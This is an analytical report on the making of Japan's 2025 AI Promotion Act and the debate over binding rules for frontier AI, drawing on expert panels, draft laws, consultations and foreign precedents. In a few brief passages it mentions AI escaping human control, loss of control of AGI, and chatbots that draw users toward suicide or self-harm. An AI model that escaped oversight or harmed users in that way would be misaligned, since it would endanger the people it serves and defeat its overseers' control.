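# Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act: how it was made, and the debate over binding rules for frontier AI

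## From voluntary guidelines to proposals for binding rules, 2023 to mid-2024

The AI Promotion Act is Japan's first law devoted to artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025. It commits the state to promoting AI and lets officials investigate and advise, but it carries no penalties. Fifteen months before it passed, legal experts working with the ruling party had proposed penalties for developers of the most powerful models, and the government returned to the idea of penalties in November 2026.

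The law's official English title is the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology (Japanese Law Translation, 2025). The Prime Minister's Office's *Outline of the Act* justified it on the grounds that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many people felt uneasy about the technology.

The Diet has two chambers, the House of Representatives (the lower house) and the House of Councillors (the upper house), and a bill normally becomes law when both pass it. Members may introduce bills, but most successful bills come from the cabinet. Officials write the text, often after an expert panel has reported, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal reviewers, checks it against existing law. After the ruling party consents and the cabinet approves the bill, a committee in each chamber examines it before the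 full chamber votes. Officials, panels and party committees have usually decided whether a bill will contain penalties before it reaches the Diet. For the AI law, the Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Materials for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau* (2025), dated January, sets out the case for a new statute and explains it article by article. The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February, according to Fukuoka's *Making Sense of the New AI Law* (2025).

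Soft law means guidelines and voluntary codes that have no legal force. A company that ignores them may lose customers, but no official can order it to comply. Binding rules, or hard law, are duties that the state can enforce, usually with orders, fines or criminal penalties. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most are foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of general data and then adapt to many tasks.

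### The AI Strategy Council and the voluntary guidelines

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government set up the AI Strategy Council in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its first meeting, on 11 May at the prime minister's office, lasted forty minutes. Kishida attended, as did Sanae Takaichi, then minister for science and technology policy and later prime minister, according to the council's minutes (AI Strategy Council, 2023).

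Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the eight-member council. Arisa Ema and Yoshihiro Kawahara also taught there. Shinichi Yamaguchi came from the International University of Japan and Atsushi Okada from the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto. The other three members ran companies: Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Research, Kunihiro Tanaka of the cloud company Sakura Internet, and Yohei Sadoshima of Cork. A diagram in the AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group's *Interim Report* shows the council beneath the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of all the ministers with the chief cabinet secretary at its head. The AI Strategy Council could only advise, but this position gave its advice a short route to the whole cabinet.

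Matsuo opened the first meeting by asking members to sort out the issues that AI raised, to set the scope of later discussion. Fifteen days later they published the AI Strategy Council's *Provisional List of Issues on AI* (2023), a non-binding document that they wrote as individual experts for officials to consult. They warned of leaks of confidential information, misuse of personal data, more sophisticated crime and cyberattacks, disinformation and infringement of intellectual property. They also argued that AI needed "guardrails" for the sake of innovation, since people would not adopt a technology they distrusted. They left national security to separate work inside the government.

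At this point Japan relied almost entirely on soft law. A chronology from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS 2025) lists the government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019 and ministry guidelines in 2019, 2021 and 2022. Two more instruments followed after the council was founded.

Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit in May 2023. By December the G7 countries had agreed international guiding principles for everyone who works with advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct for the organisations that develop it. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) calls the code the flagship document of the process. In May 2024 Kishida announced a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions that supported the process.

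On 19 April 2024, the communications and economy ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which combined earlier domestic guidelines. The document contains ten common principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. It also gives specific advice for developers, providers and users, and includes a part on advanced systems that follows the Hiroshima texts. The ministries chose a "goal-based" method, in which they described the result they wanted and let companies decide how to achieve it, and they planned to revise the text often. Officials justified this approach by saying that an ageing country needed AI to make up for lost labour, that legislation would lag behind the technology, and that detailed rules of conduct might discourage innovation.

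### The thresholds in Brussels and Washington

Those reasons became less persuasive once Japan's partners began to legislate. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and European negotiators reached political agreement on the EU AI Act that December. Both used training compute to identify the largest models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and is a rough measure of the model's scale.

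The EU's threshold was 10^25 operations. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to prepare technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and disclose information about training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", such as those above the threshold, would also have to evaluate and adversarially test their models, secure them against attack, and report serious incidents and energy efficiency. Fines under the EU's AI Act could reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, depending on the type of violation.

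The American threshold was ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, though it was 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a national-security statute. In the Cabinet Office's English wording, it instructed companies with models above the threshold to "continuously submit information on activities". The threshold was to apply until the commerce secretary defined which models were covered. The order added to voluntary commitments that large American developers had made to the White House from July 2023.

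Japanese officials noted an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That was twice the European threshold and one fifth of the American one, so OpenAI would have faced the heavier European duties but, on compute alone, no duty to report in the United States. The Europeans also stressed fundamental rights, while the Americans stressed national security. But both systems placed legal duties on the developers of the largest models, and advocates in Tokyo based their case for binding rules on this similarity.

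### The ruling party's proposals

The process began in February 2023, when the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the main governing party, created a project team on AI under Masaaki Taira, a member of the lower house. The team held seven hearings. At one, Matsuo said that AI could affect nearly all existing white-collar work. A working group of outside experts, mostly lawyers, helped the team write the LDP's *AI White Paper* (2023).

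Most of the white paper dealt with investment, data and the use of AI in government, but its fifth chapter broke with the soft-law consensus. Taira's team asked the government to study measures, including legal regulation, against serious violations of human rights, threats to national security and interference in democratic processes. AI products crossed borders, and the leading foundation models came mainly from American and European platforms. The team reasoned that if Japan deliberately chose a framework unlike the American and European ones, the risks would in time outweigh the benefits, and the Japanese market could end up isolated. Because the technology moved so fast, the team recommended guidelines and standards alongside statutes.

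The concrete proposal came in February 2024, when *Draft Proposal on Legal Governance for the Promotion of Responsible AI* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024) outlined a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". Its five signatories were the lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano, and the Hitotsubashi University professor Naoto Ikegai. Okada also sat on the AI Strategy Council. They signed as volunteers from the project team's working group, and a law firm's summary, Atsumi & Sakai's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), describes the draft as a private proposal to the party's team, which Taira chaired. Akihisa Shiozaki, an LDP lawmaker whom Kwaak (2026), in *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*, calls an architect of the party's AI policy, did not sign it.

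Under the draft, the government would designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale and for certain purposes as "specific AI foundation model developers". Small models and start-ups would fall outside. The drafters did not settle on a measure of scale, and offered the number of parameters, the training data and generality of purpose as candidates. They also left open whether developers should notify the government first, and whether the law should reach only models in use in Japan. Designated developers would have had seven duties:

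- to test models in especially high-risk areas for safety, both in-house and through outsiders;
- to share information about risks with other companies and with the government;
- to invest in cybersecurity that protects unpublished model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model;
- to have third parties find and report vulnerabilities;
- to adopt ways of telling users that they are dealing with generative AI;
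- to publish the abilities and limits of their models;
- to promote research on the risks of AI to society.

The drafters took the list from the voluntary commitments made in Washington, leaving out only the eighth, a promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The enforcement provisions were new. The statute would state each duty in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards, an arrangement known as co-regulation. Developers would regularly report their compliance to the state or to a third party such as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government had founded that month to work on methods of evaluating AI safety. The state would review the reports, publish its assessment and ask for corrections where necessary. After a breach or an incident, it could demand further reports and send inspectors.

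The proposal would have enforced all this with surcharges and criminal penalties, in amounts to be decided later. It was not quite consistent about what would trigger them. In the detailed outline, the penalties follow a failure to report or the breach of an order, which is how Atsumi & Sakai read the scheme. In the closing summary, they follow the breach of "duties and orders", which could include a failure to test a model at all. The difference would matter greatly to a developer that reported honestly on poor safeguards, because only the second version could punish it for the safeguards themselves without the breach of an order.

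To show why guidelines were not enough, the five drafters described two scenarios. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers a frontier model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data, security or handling of information. In the second, an American or European developer cooperates voluntarily in normal times, but when something goes wrong it responds first to the authorities that have legal powers over it, and the Japanese government finds out later and in less detail. The second scenario is more persuasive because a company with customers and offices in Japan has reason to answer a lawful demand there. The company in the first scenario may have neither, and Japan might never be able to collect a fine from it.

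In the same month, Reuters cited a report in the business daily Nikkei that the LDP would ask the government for legislation within the year, with penal provisions for foundation model developers such as OpenAI (Sugiyama and Komiya, *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*). The party's own emphasis was broader in the LDP's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), which Taira's project team issued on 11 April with the subtitle "Toward the world's most AI-friendly country". It placed a chapter on competitiveness ahead of one on safety, and the government later used nearly the same slogan for the Act.

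### The government paper of May 2024

Officials had been working on the question of regulation since November 2023, after critics objected that self-regulation might not reduce risks enough and that fair competition might require regulation. They gave their answer in the AI Strategy Team's *On the Approach to AI Regulation* (2024). Hideki Murai, an aide to Kishida, led the team, which consisted of officials from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency and several ministries, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Team*.

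The officials proposed to use soft law as far as possible and to examine binding rules for AI in high-risk uses and for AI that could lead to crime or violations of human rights. They set out considerations for and against regulation but gave no formula for deciding when soft law falls short. Regulation could reassure the public and so increase the use of AI. It would also cost companies money, might discourage some from starting new projects, and would be hard to enforce online against developers who ignored it. Anyone proposing a binding rule would therefore have to show that it was necessary and fair, and make its terms clear.

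They then divided the field by role and level of risk. The roles were developers, who build models; providers, who put them into products and services; and users, who use them in their work.

| | High impact, high risk | Low impact, low risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | Consider whether a law should supplement the guidelines | Avoid regulation; rely on the guidelines |
| **Providers and users** | Regulate through sector laws where these exist; elsewhere, build up specific requirements | Rely on the guidelines, published governance policies and voluntary certification |

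The officials saw little need for a general AI statute covering providers and users. Japanese law already required approval for medical devices and self-driving vehicles, whether or not they used AI. Some employers used AI to screen video interviews, but people still checked the candidates the software rejected. The officials thought new rules would become necessary if AI began to replace human judgement instead of assisting it.

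Developers of the largest models posed a different problem, because a flaw in one model spreads into many products, and the companies and people downstream may be unable to correct it. If Japan did legislate, the officials favoured co-regulation like that in the February draft. A statute drawing on the Hiroshima texts would set the basic duties, and AISI or a similar body would write detailed standards with industry. The law would have to cover foreign developers. The officials doubted that compute alone could define its scope, since future models might perform better without being larger, and they preferred to consider size together with use. They mentioned only briefly, among "other risks", some academics' warning that AI might escape human control.

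A separate passage dealt with AI that people were likely to misuse. The officials wanted the government to investigate harm, publish its findings and warn the public, and they noted calls for improvement orders and for naming the companies responsible. The 2025 Act was much closer to the milder measures in this passage than to the proposals for large developers.

In February 2025, Hiroki Habuka wrote in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that the party draft and the May paper had been strong signals that regulation was coming, and that both had recommended new rules for large foundation models. The draft did recommend such rules, but the May paper recommended only a study of whether they were needed.

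Murai's team took the paper to the council on 22 May 2024. According to the minutes of the AI Strategy Council (2024), seven members attended and the meeting again lasted forty minutes. Takaichi reviewed events abroad, including the final adoption of the EU AI Act the day before, and asked for frank opinions, but took no position on binding rules. Takeaki Matsumoto, the communications minister, wanted any system to widen opportunities as well as contain risks, and focused on disinformation. In written remarks, Taku Ishii, parliamentary vice-minister for the economy, gave priority to spreading the new business guidelines.

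The minutes, which don't name the speakers, record only favourable comments on the paper from members. One member expected the plan to examine legal rules for high-risk AI to draw criticism because people had not yet agreed on what "high risk" meant or which rules would suit it. Another objected to leaving companies to operate in a legal grey area. A third wanted incentives to go with the soft law. The members agreed easily because the officials had asked only for further study, so no member had to choose a threshold, a duty or a penalty.

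Murai, by then deputy chief cabinet secretary, spent much of the closing speech on Japan's weakness as an AI developer. Matsuo had told the meeting that Japan, once losing 20 to 80, was now losing 30 to 70. Murai answered that OpenAI had released GPT-4o only three months after announcing its video generator Sora, and that Japan's capacity was still far from sufficient. Murai also promised to keep examining what regulatory system Japan should have, with advice from scholars, companies and users. In July the government gave that task to a new panel, the AI Institutional Study Group, which Matsuo also chaired. Its members included Ikegai and Tonomura, two of the five who had drafted the law with penalties, according to the AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group's *Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2024).

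## The study group and its interim report, July 2024 to February 2025

The AI Institutional Study Group had to advise on whether Japan needed an AI law and, if so, what it should contain. Matsuo's deputy was Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI. Of the other twelve members, Keiji Tonomura and Shinnosuke Fukuoka were practising lawyers, and four, including Naoto Ikegai, came from universities. Three came from industry bodies: the Japan Deep Learning Association, the Software Association of Japan and Keidanren, the country's main business federation. Fujitsu and NTT each had an employee on the panel, and Yuka Kakinuma came from an association of consumer advisers. Nobody came from an organisation of authors, artists or publishers, and members of the public later complained about this.

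The members worked from four principles: to promote innovation while dealing with risk, to keep the rules flexible enough for a fast-changing technology, to make them compatible with other countries' systems, and to have the government itself buy and use AI properly. The first two were close to what Kishida had asked for at the opening meeting on 2 August 2024. He said that any new legislation would be friendly to business and innovation and able to adapt to the technology, according to the website Japan Up Close (2024).

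The group met seven times and used three of those meetings, in August and September, to hear from fifteen parties named in the interim report. Google, Microsoft and Meta appeared, as did the Japanese developers ABEJA and Preferred Networks, but OpenAI did not. The education company Benesse, Yamato Transport, the bank SMBC and the city of Kobe spoke as users of AI. The others were NTT, two professors, a lawyer, a research network and a committee on technical standards.

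### The debate on 26 December 2024

The group did not meet again for more than three months. By the time it did, Shigeru Ishiba had replaced Kishida as prime minister, and officials had completed a draft of the interim report. On 26 December the members commented on the draft from 8:30 to 9:30 and joined the AI Strategy Council at the prime minister's office at 10:00. By 10:30 both panels had approved it without objection. Three signatories of the February 2024 draft law, Tonomura, Ikegai and Okada, attended both meetings.

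The AI Institutional Study Group's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting* (2024) do not name the speakers at the earlier session. One member opposed penalties in the first law because discussion would get stuck on the details of each duty. The member thought it better to start with something flexible and consider the next stage once the law was in operation. Another wanted any duties to be clear and no wider than necessary, so that companies would not hold back. But another member said that hard law had a large effect on foreign companies, and that the panel had to consider consumers as well as the business environment when judging whether Japan needed it. Someone else warned that in three years AI might pose risks that the law could not address.

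The AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group's *Minutes of the 12th and 6th Joint Meeting* (2024), which also omit members' names, record sharper disagreement. One member described investment frauds that used deepfakes and called for strict legal regulation of fraud against consumers. A speaker who sided with business wanted officials to rely on existing law and guidelines, find the gaps industry by industry, and only then discuss binding rules.

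Another member cited hiring as an example that counted against relying on guidelines. Japanese employers had begun to use AI to screen job applicants. Under the OECD's AI principles, which Japan helped write, people harmed by an AI decision should receive an explanation and a chance to challenge it. The member did not believe that Japanese recruiters followed this principle, and wanted ministries to enforce existing laws and fill any gaps.

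Matsuo thought the choice between hard and soft law was too simple, and suggested that the system in the draft might be the most advanced in the world because it would give the government some power to investigate. Prime Minister Ishiba told ministers to submit a bill to the Diet early. He wanted it to both speed up innovation and address risk, and promised to investigate malicious cases and collect information from AI developers.

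### The case for a law without penalties

The panel started from the view that existing law already dealt with many of the harms from AI. In the final version of its report, it cited three criminal cases: pornographic videos with celebrities' faces added, malware written with generative AI, and a fraud that used invented female characters. Any new rule would therefore have to add to what the criminal code, copyright law and industry-specific statutes already covered.

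The panel wrote that penalties make rules effective by letting public bodies use compulsion, but may also hold back the field they cover. It added that a rule restricting people's rights must be clear, so officials need time to settle its scope, which makes the law inflexible. The panel gave no example of a field that penalties had held back. Its point about time is stronger, but it applies mainly to penalties for technical failings, such as not running a particular safety test. It applies much less to indirect penalties, which punish a company for defying a government demand or order rather than for the underlying conduct. Legislators can define a refusal to answer a lawful request without knowing how future models will work. The panel treated penalties as a single category and did not consider indirect penalties separately.

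The panel also argued that Japanese firms, which it said had a reputation for strict compliance, might respond to new rules by hesitating more than necessary over research and new services. It said this could damage Japan's competitiveness for years because the field moved so fast. The panel cited no evidence for the reputation. According to the Cabinet Office's consultation results, the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) objected that foreign companies supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan, so the habits of Japanese firms were a poor basis for the discussion. The panel's argument also counts against duties without penalties. If Japanese firms are so careful that any new rule deters them, such a duty should deter them too, while a less careful foreign firm could ignore it.

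The panel concluded from these premises that the law should regulate only what voluntary effort could not be expected to achieve. It did not say how long officials should wait for voluntary effort to work, or what would count as failure. JEITA asked the government to state its reasons whenever it decided that voluntary effort would not be enough, and an association for the use of financial data asked for specific examples. Officials noted both requests but added neither to the text.

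The panel still wanted a statute because it thought writing companies' duties into law would impose some discipline even without penalties. This is plausible for a company that cares about its reputation or sells to the Japanese government. The December draft had made this point about laws "without regulation", which made little sense, and the panel changed the phrase to "without penalties" after a trade association queried it.

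The panel argued that the law had to cover foreign providers too, since excluding them would put Japanese competitors at a disadvantage. It suggested dealing with them through their Japanese branches or representatives. It admitted that some foreign companies would be hard to make comply and recommended clear rules to cover them, but did not explain how officials could enforce those rules against a company with no presence in Japan.

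The panel's recommendations divided as follows:

| Matter | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Central leadership and a national AI strategy | Establish by statute, with power to ask ministries for cooperation |
| Guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process | Government to prepare them under the law; companies to follow them voluntarily |
| Information on how companies develop and use AI | Statute to let the government ask Japanese and foreign companies for cooperation |
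| Serious incidents, actual or likely | Statutory basis for investigating, advising those involved and informing the public |
| Medical devices, vehicles and infrastructure | Keep to existing laws; revise them if new risks exceed their scope |
| Weapons development and cyberattacks | Further study by the ministries concerned |
| Criteria for regulating particular models | Further study |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Watch the duties that other countries impose |

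AISI would continue its research and would support the new leadership body. The panels' English summary, *Overviews of Interim Report*, adds in a note that "legal systems should continue to be reviewed" once these measures are in place. The panels set no date for that review.

### How the panel dealt with frontier AI

The panel proposed no separate duties for developers of frontier models. Like officials in May 2024, it doubted that training compute was a good threshold. It had the same doubts about the number of users, and left the choice of criteria to further study. The panel wrote this passage a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted wide attention in Japan, in January 2025, with a small, cheap and capable model that seemed to support these doubts. In the CSIS analysis, Habuka interprets the passage as a rejection of rules aimed only at large models. Its wording is more tentative,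 but the practical result was the same because the panel recommended no duty that a threshold could trigger.

Compute is an imperfect measure because a threshold can miss a small model with dangerous abilities. This is a reason to add other criteria, but it does not show that the largest models need no special rules. Several commenters recognized this distinction. Salesforce called compute an important factor that should not be the only one, and JEITA preferred to align with other countries, including on compute, for compatibility.

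Part III.3 covers the gravest risks in less than a page. For threats to life and safety, the panel left each ministry to apply its existing laws and keep talking to its industry. It defined systemic risk as the danger that one system's failure spreads to others and causes serious harm over a wide area, and imagined a future in which many connected AI systems that support society behave unexpectedly. A member of the public pointed out that the EU's AI Act used the term differently, but the panel kept its definition. On national security, it named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and said only that the ministries concerned should examine what more to do.

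A table elsewhere in the report lists fourteen kinds of risk and the main Japanese laws that apply to them, such as the Unfair Competition Prevention Act for leaks of trade secrets. The last risk is that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and society falls into disorder, and for this the panel wrote "none" in the column for laws. The panel described AGI as AI able to perform varied tasks at a human level.

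One other row of the table in the December draft listed no law. It covered harmful relationships between people and AI, with the example of a user who becomes absorbed in conversations with a chatbot and commits suicide. After a member of the public suggested it, officials added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention to that row. The act guides public policy on prevention and does not regulate chatbots, so a law's presence in the table is weak evidence that it controls the risk. JEITA had proposed that if Japan wrote a new AI law, it should concentrate on the two risks that no existing law addressed. This was a striking suggestion from an industry body, and it followed directly from the panel's principle of legislating only where existing law falls short. Officials replied that they would take it as a reference for future policy.

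### Public opinion and the consultation

In the introduction to its report, the panel cited a KPMG survey of 17,193 people in 17 countries. Only 13% of respondents in Japan thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed. In Japan, 77% thought AI needed regulation, which put the country near the middle. In another survey, of 4,000 people, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against AI misuse and AI-related crime.

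These figures support legislating more than they support the law the panel recommended. The panel proposed to rely mainly on existing laws, which few people trusted, and it did not return to the survey when it argued against penalties, although the 77% who wanted regulation did not necessarily want fines for developers. The panel also worried that only 9.1% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States. AI-specific regulation cannot have caused that gap, because it opened while Japan had no AI statute, but distrust may have contributed.

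The government published the draft after the meetings of 26 December and took comments from 27 December to 23 January. It received 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. The largest group of individual comments, 975, concerned the passage on law and soft law. Officials began their summary of the main opinions from individuals with the view that existing laws and guidelines were not enough and that Japan needed regulation with penalties, but they did not count how many people held it. Individuals also asked for disclosure of training data, watermarks on AI-generated images, and seats for rights holders on the panel. Most of these opinions concerned copyright, deepfakes and disinformation, so they are evidence of demand for binding rules but not much evidence of views on frontier models. People who answer a consultation are also not a representative sample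 of the public.

Many companies wanted the government to require less of them. Amazon urged officials to request only the minimum information connected to a specific risk. Microsoft wanted any duty to report incidents to cover confirmed accidents and not near misses. But the Cabinet Office's document also shows that some companies accepted legal duties. NTT Data thought it would be useful to require developers to give certain information to companies that build services on their models. SoftBank feared that some foreign firms would weigh the risk of penalties against their profits and move into legal grey areas, and asked for consistent regulation at home and abroad. The accounting-software company Yayoi did not object to investigative powers in certain cases, provided officials used compulsion only for serious threats to people's lives, health or property. The Japan Association of New Economy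 opposed penalties because they might discourage innovation, and thought statutory duties could be effective without them.

Officials responded to the calls for penalties by adding a list of crimes police could pursue under existing law and examples of what the future guidelines might contain, such as steps to reduce inappropriate outputs and to share information about a model's risks. The panel also added human rights, and privacy in particular, to the principles the government must respect when it asks companies for information. It changed its slogan from the easiest country for AI research and implementation to the easiest in the world for developing and using AI, and asked for a legal system based on "human-centred values". The passages on penalties, compute and national security did not change in substance.

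On 4 February 2025, the secretariat told the panels that the changes did not alter the essential content, according to the AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group's *Minutes of the 13th and 7th Joint Meeting* (2025). One member argued that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation. Another supported the report on behalf of business, and nobody objected to its adoption.

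### The change of direction in Washington

On 20 January 2025, while the consultation was still open, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, one of the two foreign precedents for legal duties on large developers. Three days later Trump signed a new order calling for an action plan and a review of the measures taken under the old one. Microsoft pointed out the revocation in its comments, and the panel updated its text.

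Habuka concluded that Japan, like its allies, was "hitting the brakes" on AI regulation. CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025) also describes the panel as scaling back the ambitions of 2024. This was a clear retreat from the February 2024 draft law, whose seven duties, inspections and penalties were all gone. The official position changed less, since the May 2024 paper had promised only further study.

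Habuka names four causes: the complexity of AI risks, the difficulty of assessing advanced models, the deregulatory trend under Trump, and the October 2024 general election, in which the LDP lost its majority. The revocation cannot explain the panel's choice, because the December draft already contained the argument against penalties and the recommendation for voluntary guidelines. Trump's election in November, on a promise to repeal the order, came early enough to influence the panel, but the minutes of the December meetings do not mention it. The revocation probably just made it easier to defend a decision the panel had already made.

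Habuka thought the lighter approach was reasonable because AI mostly amplifies existing risks and creates few new ones. This argument applies better to fraud and defamation than to loss of control, a risk for which the panel could find no law. Habuka also criticised the panel for holding its discussions in private, and warned that if disclosure was voluntary, companies that cooperated might be criticised for what they disclosed while those that refused escaped scrutiny.

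After the election, the government needed opposition votes to pass any bill, which gave it another reason to be cautious. At the end of the February meeting, Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, said the government aimed to submit an AI bill during that Diet session.

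## The bill and its passage through the Diet, December 2024 to September 2025

By the time Kiuchi promised a bill in February 2025, officials had been writing it for at least two months. In a December 2024 paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the Cabinet Office included draft wording for all 28 articles and asked for a cabinet decision in late February. The public consultation on the interim report, which covered whether Japan needed such a law, did not close until 23 January. By then the bill already had its structure and much of its wording.

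### Drafting the bill

Officials laid out the draft articles side by side with a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which they followed closely. That law states principles, gives various bodies general responsibilities, requires a national plan and creates a headquarters to promote it. Officials called such statutes "laws of principle". These laws mainly direct the state, so choosing this model left little room for a regulator with powers over companies.

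The Bureau had to be sure that existing law did not already cover the subject. In their January 2025 paper, officials argued that two broader statutes left a gap. The Basic Act on Science, Technology and Innovation covered research, and the Basic Act on the Formation of a Digital Society covered the use of information. But AI moved from basic research to public use so quickly that the stages overlapped, and officials wanted one body to oversee them all. Neither statute covered national security, although AI had both military and civilian uses. Officials also argued that AI development needed data and computing facilities so large that the state should provide them for shared use.

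These are good reasons for a national plan and a coordinating body, but they have little bearing on whether companies' duties should be enforceable. When officials explained the articles one by one, they said businesses should have a duty because companies that use AI connect research with everyday life, which made their role very important. They did not compare a duty to cooperate with a duty backed by orders or penalties. The 2014 law asks businesses to "endeavour" to cooperate with government measures. The AI bill required them to cooperate, which is firmer wording but no easier to enforce.

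In December, officials named private developers of AI systems among the research bodies that "must cooperate". By January, they had softened the text, removing the reference to private developers and asking research bodies only to endeavour to cooperate. A company that sells a chatbot must still cooperate as a business, but a laboratory that trains a powerful model without using it commercially may only have to endeavour to do so.

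Officials also defended the use of non-binding guidelines. They wrote that international norms such as the Hiroshima texts did not necessarily require governments to bind their citizens, so Japan could follow those norms through such guidelines. This answers a legal objection to soft law but leaves open whether companies would follow the guidelines.

### What the Act provides

The Act defines AI-related technology as technology that artificially reproduces the human intellectual abilities of cognition, inference and judgement, together with systems that use it to process information and produce results. The Cabinet Office mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, but it also meant the definition to include supporting technology, such as chips that speed up training and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. The Act has no separate category for frontier AI, so a developer of the most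 capable models has the same duties as a shop that puts a simple chatbot on its website.

The prime minister chairs the new AI Strategic Headquarters. The chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and all the other ministers are members. The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, which sets out the government's policy and planned measures, and the cabinet then approves it. The headquarters also coordinates the ministries and can ask them, as well as local governments and public bodies, for documents and explanations.

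Much of the Act concerns promotion. The state must support research from basic science to practical use, train specialists and educate the public. It must also help researchers and companies share computing facilities and datasets. Officials gave the example of opening the state's large collections of Japanese text so that models could produce more natural Japanese. The Act also requires the government to use AI in its own work, which officials hoped would show a wary public that the technology was useful.

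The provisions on risk start from Article 3, which recognises that AI can facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement if people develop or use it wrongly. It calls for transparency and other measures in response. Officials gave the Bureau four examples:

- a developer trains a model on data about computer viruses so that people without expertise can make malware;
- a developer knowingly trains on a pirate website and takes no steps to prevent outputs that resemble existing works;
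- a fraudster generates a synthetic copy of someone's voice;
- an employee enters customers' details into an AI service without knowing who will receive them.

In each example, a person acts dishonestly or carelessly. None concerns a model that its developer cannot control, which is the risk that the study group had found no existing law to cover.

Three articles set out how the state and companies should deal with risk. Article 13 requires the state to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. Article 7 requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI products and services to cooperate with national and local government measures. Article 16 requires the state to gather information on AI in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and consider countermeasures. Based on its findings, the state gives guidance, advice and information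 to research bodies, businesses and others.

The part of Article 16 on harm covers infringements of rights that have already resulted from a wrongful purpose or an inappropriate method. It would not apply if a developer found in testing that an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon, because nobody would yet have been harmed. Officials could still ask about the model under their general power to gather information, but they had described that power to the Bureau mainly as a basis for surveys of how organisations develop and use AI.

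Supplementary Article 2 of the Act also requires the government to review how the law is working, taking account of international trends and other social and economic changes, and to act if it finds this necessary. The clause sets no date. In January, officials said they would consider further steps, including legislation, if a risk that was not yet apparent emerged or seemed likely to. The government could therefore propose binding rules later without having to admit that the original law had been a mistake.

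### If a chatbot provider refuses to answer

Suppose a chatbot has encouraged several users to harm themselves, and its provider declines to tell officials how it tested the product.

Article 7 supports the officials' request because it gives the provider, which offers a service that uses AI, a legal duty to cooperate. A flat refusal is hard to reconcile with that duty. Officials can ask again, and the headquarters can also make a request under Article 25, which lets it seek cooperation from private parties when it sees a particular need, although officials had presented this clause to the Bureau as a way to consult outside experts. Neither request can become an order, and the Act does not let officials search the provider's offices, suspend the chatbot or impose a fine.

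Without the provider's answers, officials could still collect accounts from users, researchers and other companies and advise the provider based on what they learned, but the provider could ignore that advice too. Officials could warn the public, or use another law if one applied, although they might not have the facts to tell. The government could also propose a stronger law.

Jiji Press' *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025) reported that the law also allows the government to disclose the names of malicious businesses when AI is used in crime. The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) similarly reported that the government could name companies that used generative AI for unscrupulous activities.

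The Act has no express provision for naming companies. The only thing it specifically requires the government to make public is the Basic Plan. The reports were probably based on Article 16, under which the state can provide information and take "other necessary measures". Officials told the Bureau that this would include warnings about cases that might infringe people's rights. A useful warning about a product may have to identify it, so the government can argue that it may name a company. But the Act does not specify what a company must have done to be named, or whether it may respond before it is named, and a company could dispute the government's reading.

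### The bill in the Diet

The cabinet approved the bill and submitted it to the Diet on 28 February 2025, on the schedule officials had set in December. The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill cited figures on AI investment and use to show that Japan was behind.

Private investment in AI in Japan was about $0.7 billion in 2023, the 12th highest in the world, compared with about $67.2 billion in the United States, which ranked first. The study group had noted that 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56% in China and 35% in Germany. The relative gap was smaller among companies, with 47% using generative AI in their work in Japan, 73% in Germany and 85% in the United States.

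These figures show a gap, but the Act commits no specific sum to closing it. Article 10 says only that the state will take the legislative, financial and other measures it needs to carry out its policies.

Officials had cited two surveys in their January paper to link the gap to public anxiety. In a 2024 poll, about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than anxious about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it were more anxious than hopeful. In a separate survey, more than half of the people who did not want to use AI in future, or felt unable to, mentioned concerns such as accuracy, safety or privacy. Officials concluded that Japan had to relieve people's anxiety if it wanted more of them to use AI. The second survey supports this more directly, because the poll could also mean that using AI makes people less anxious, or that hopeful people are more likely to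 try it.

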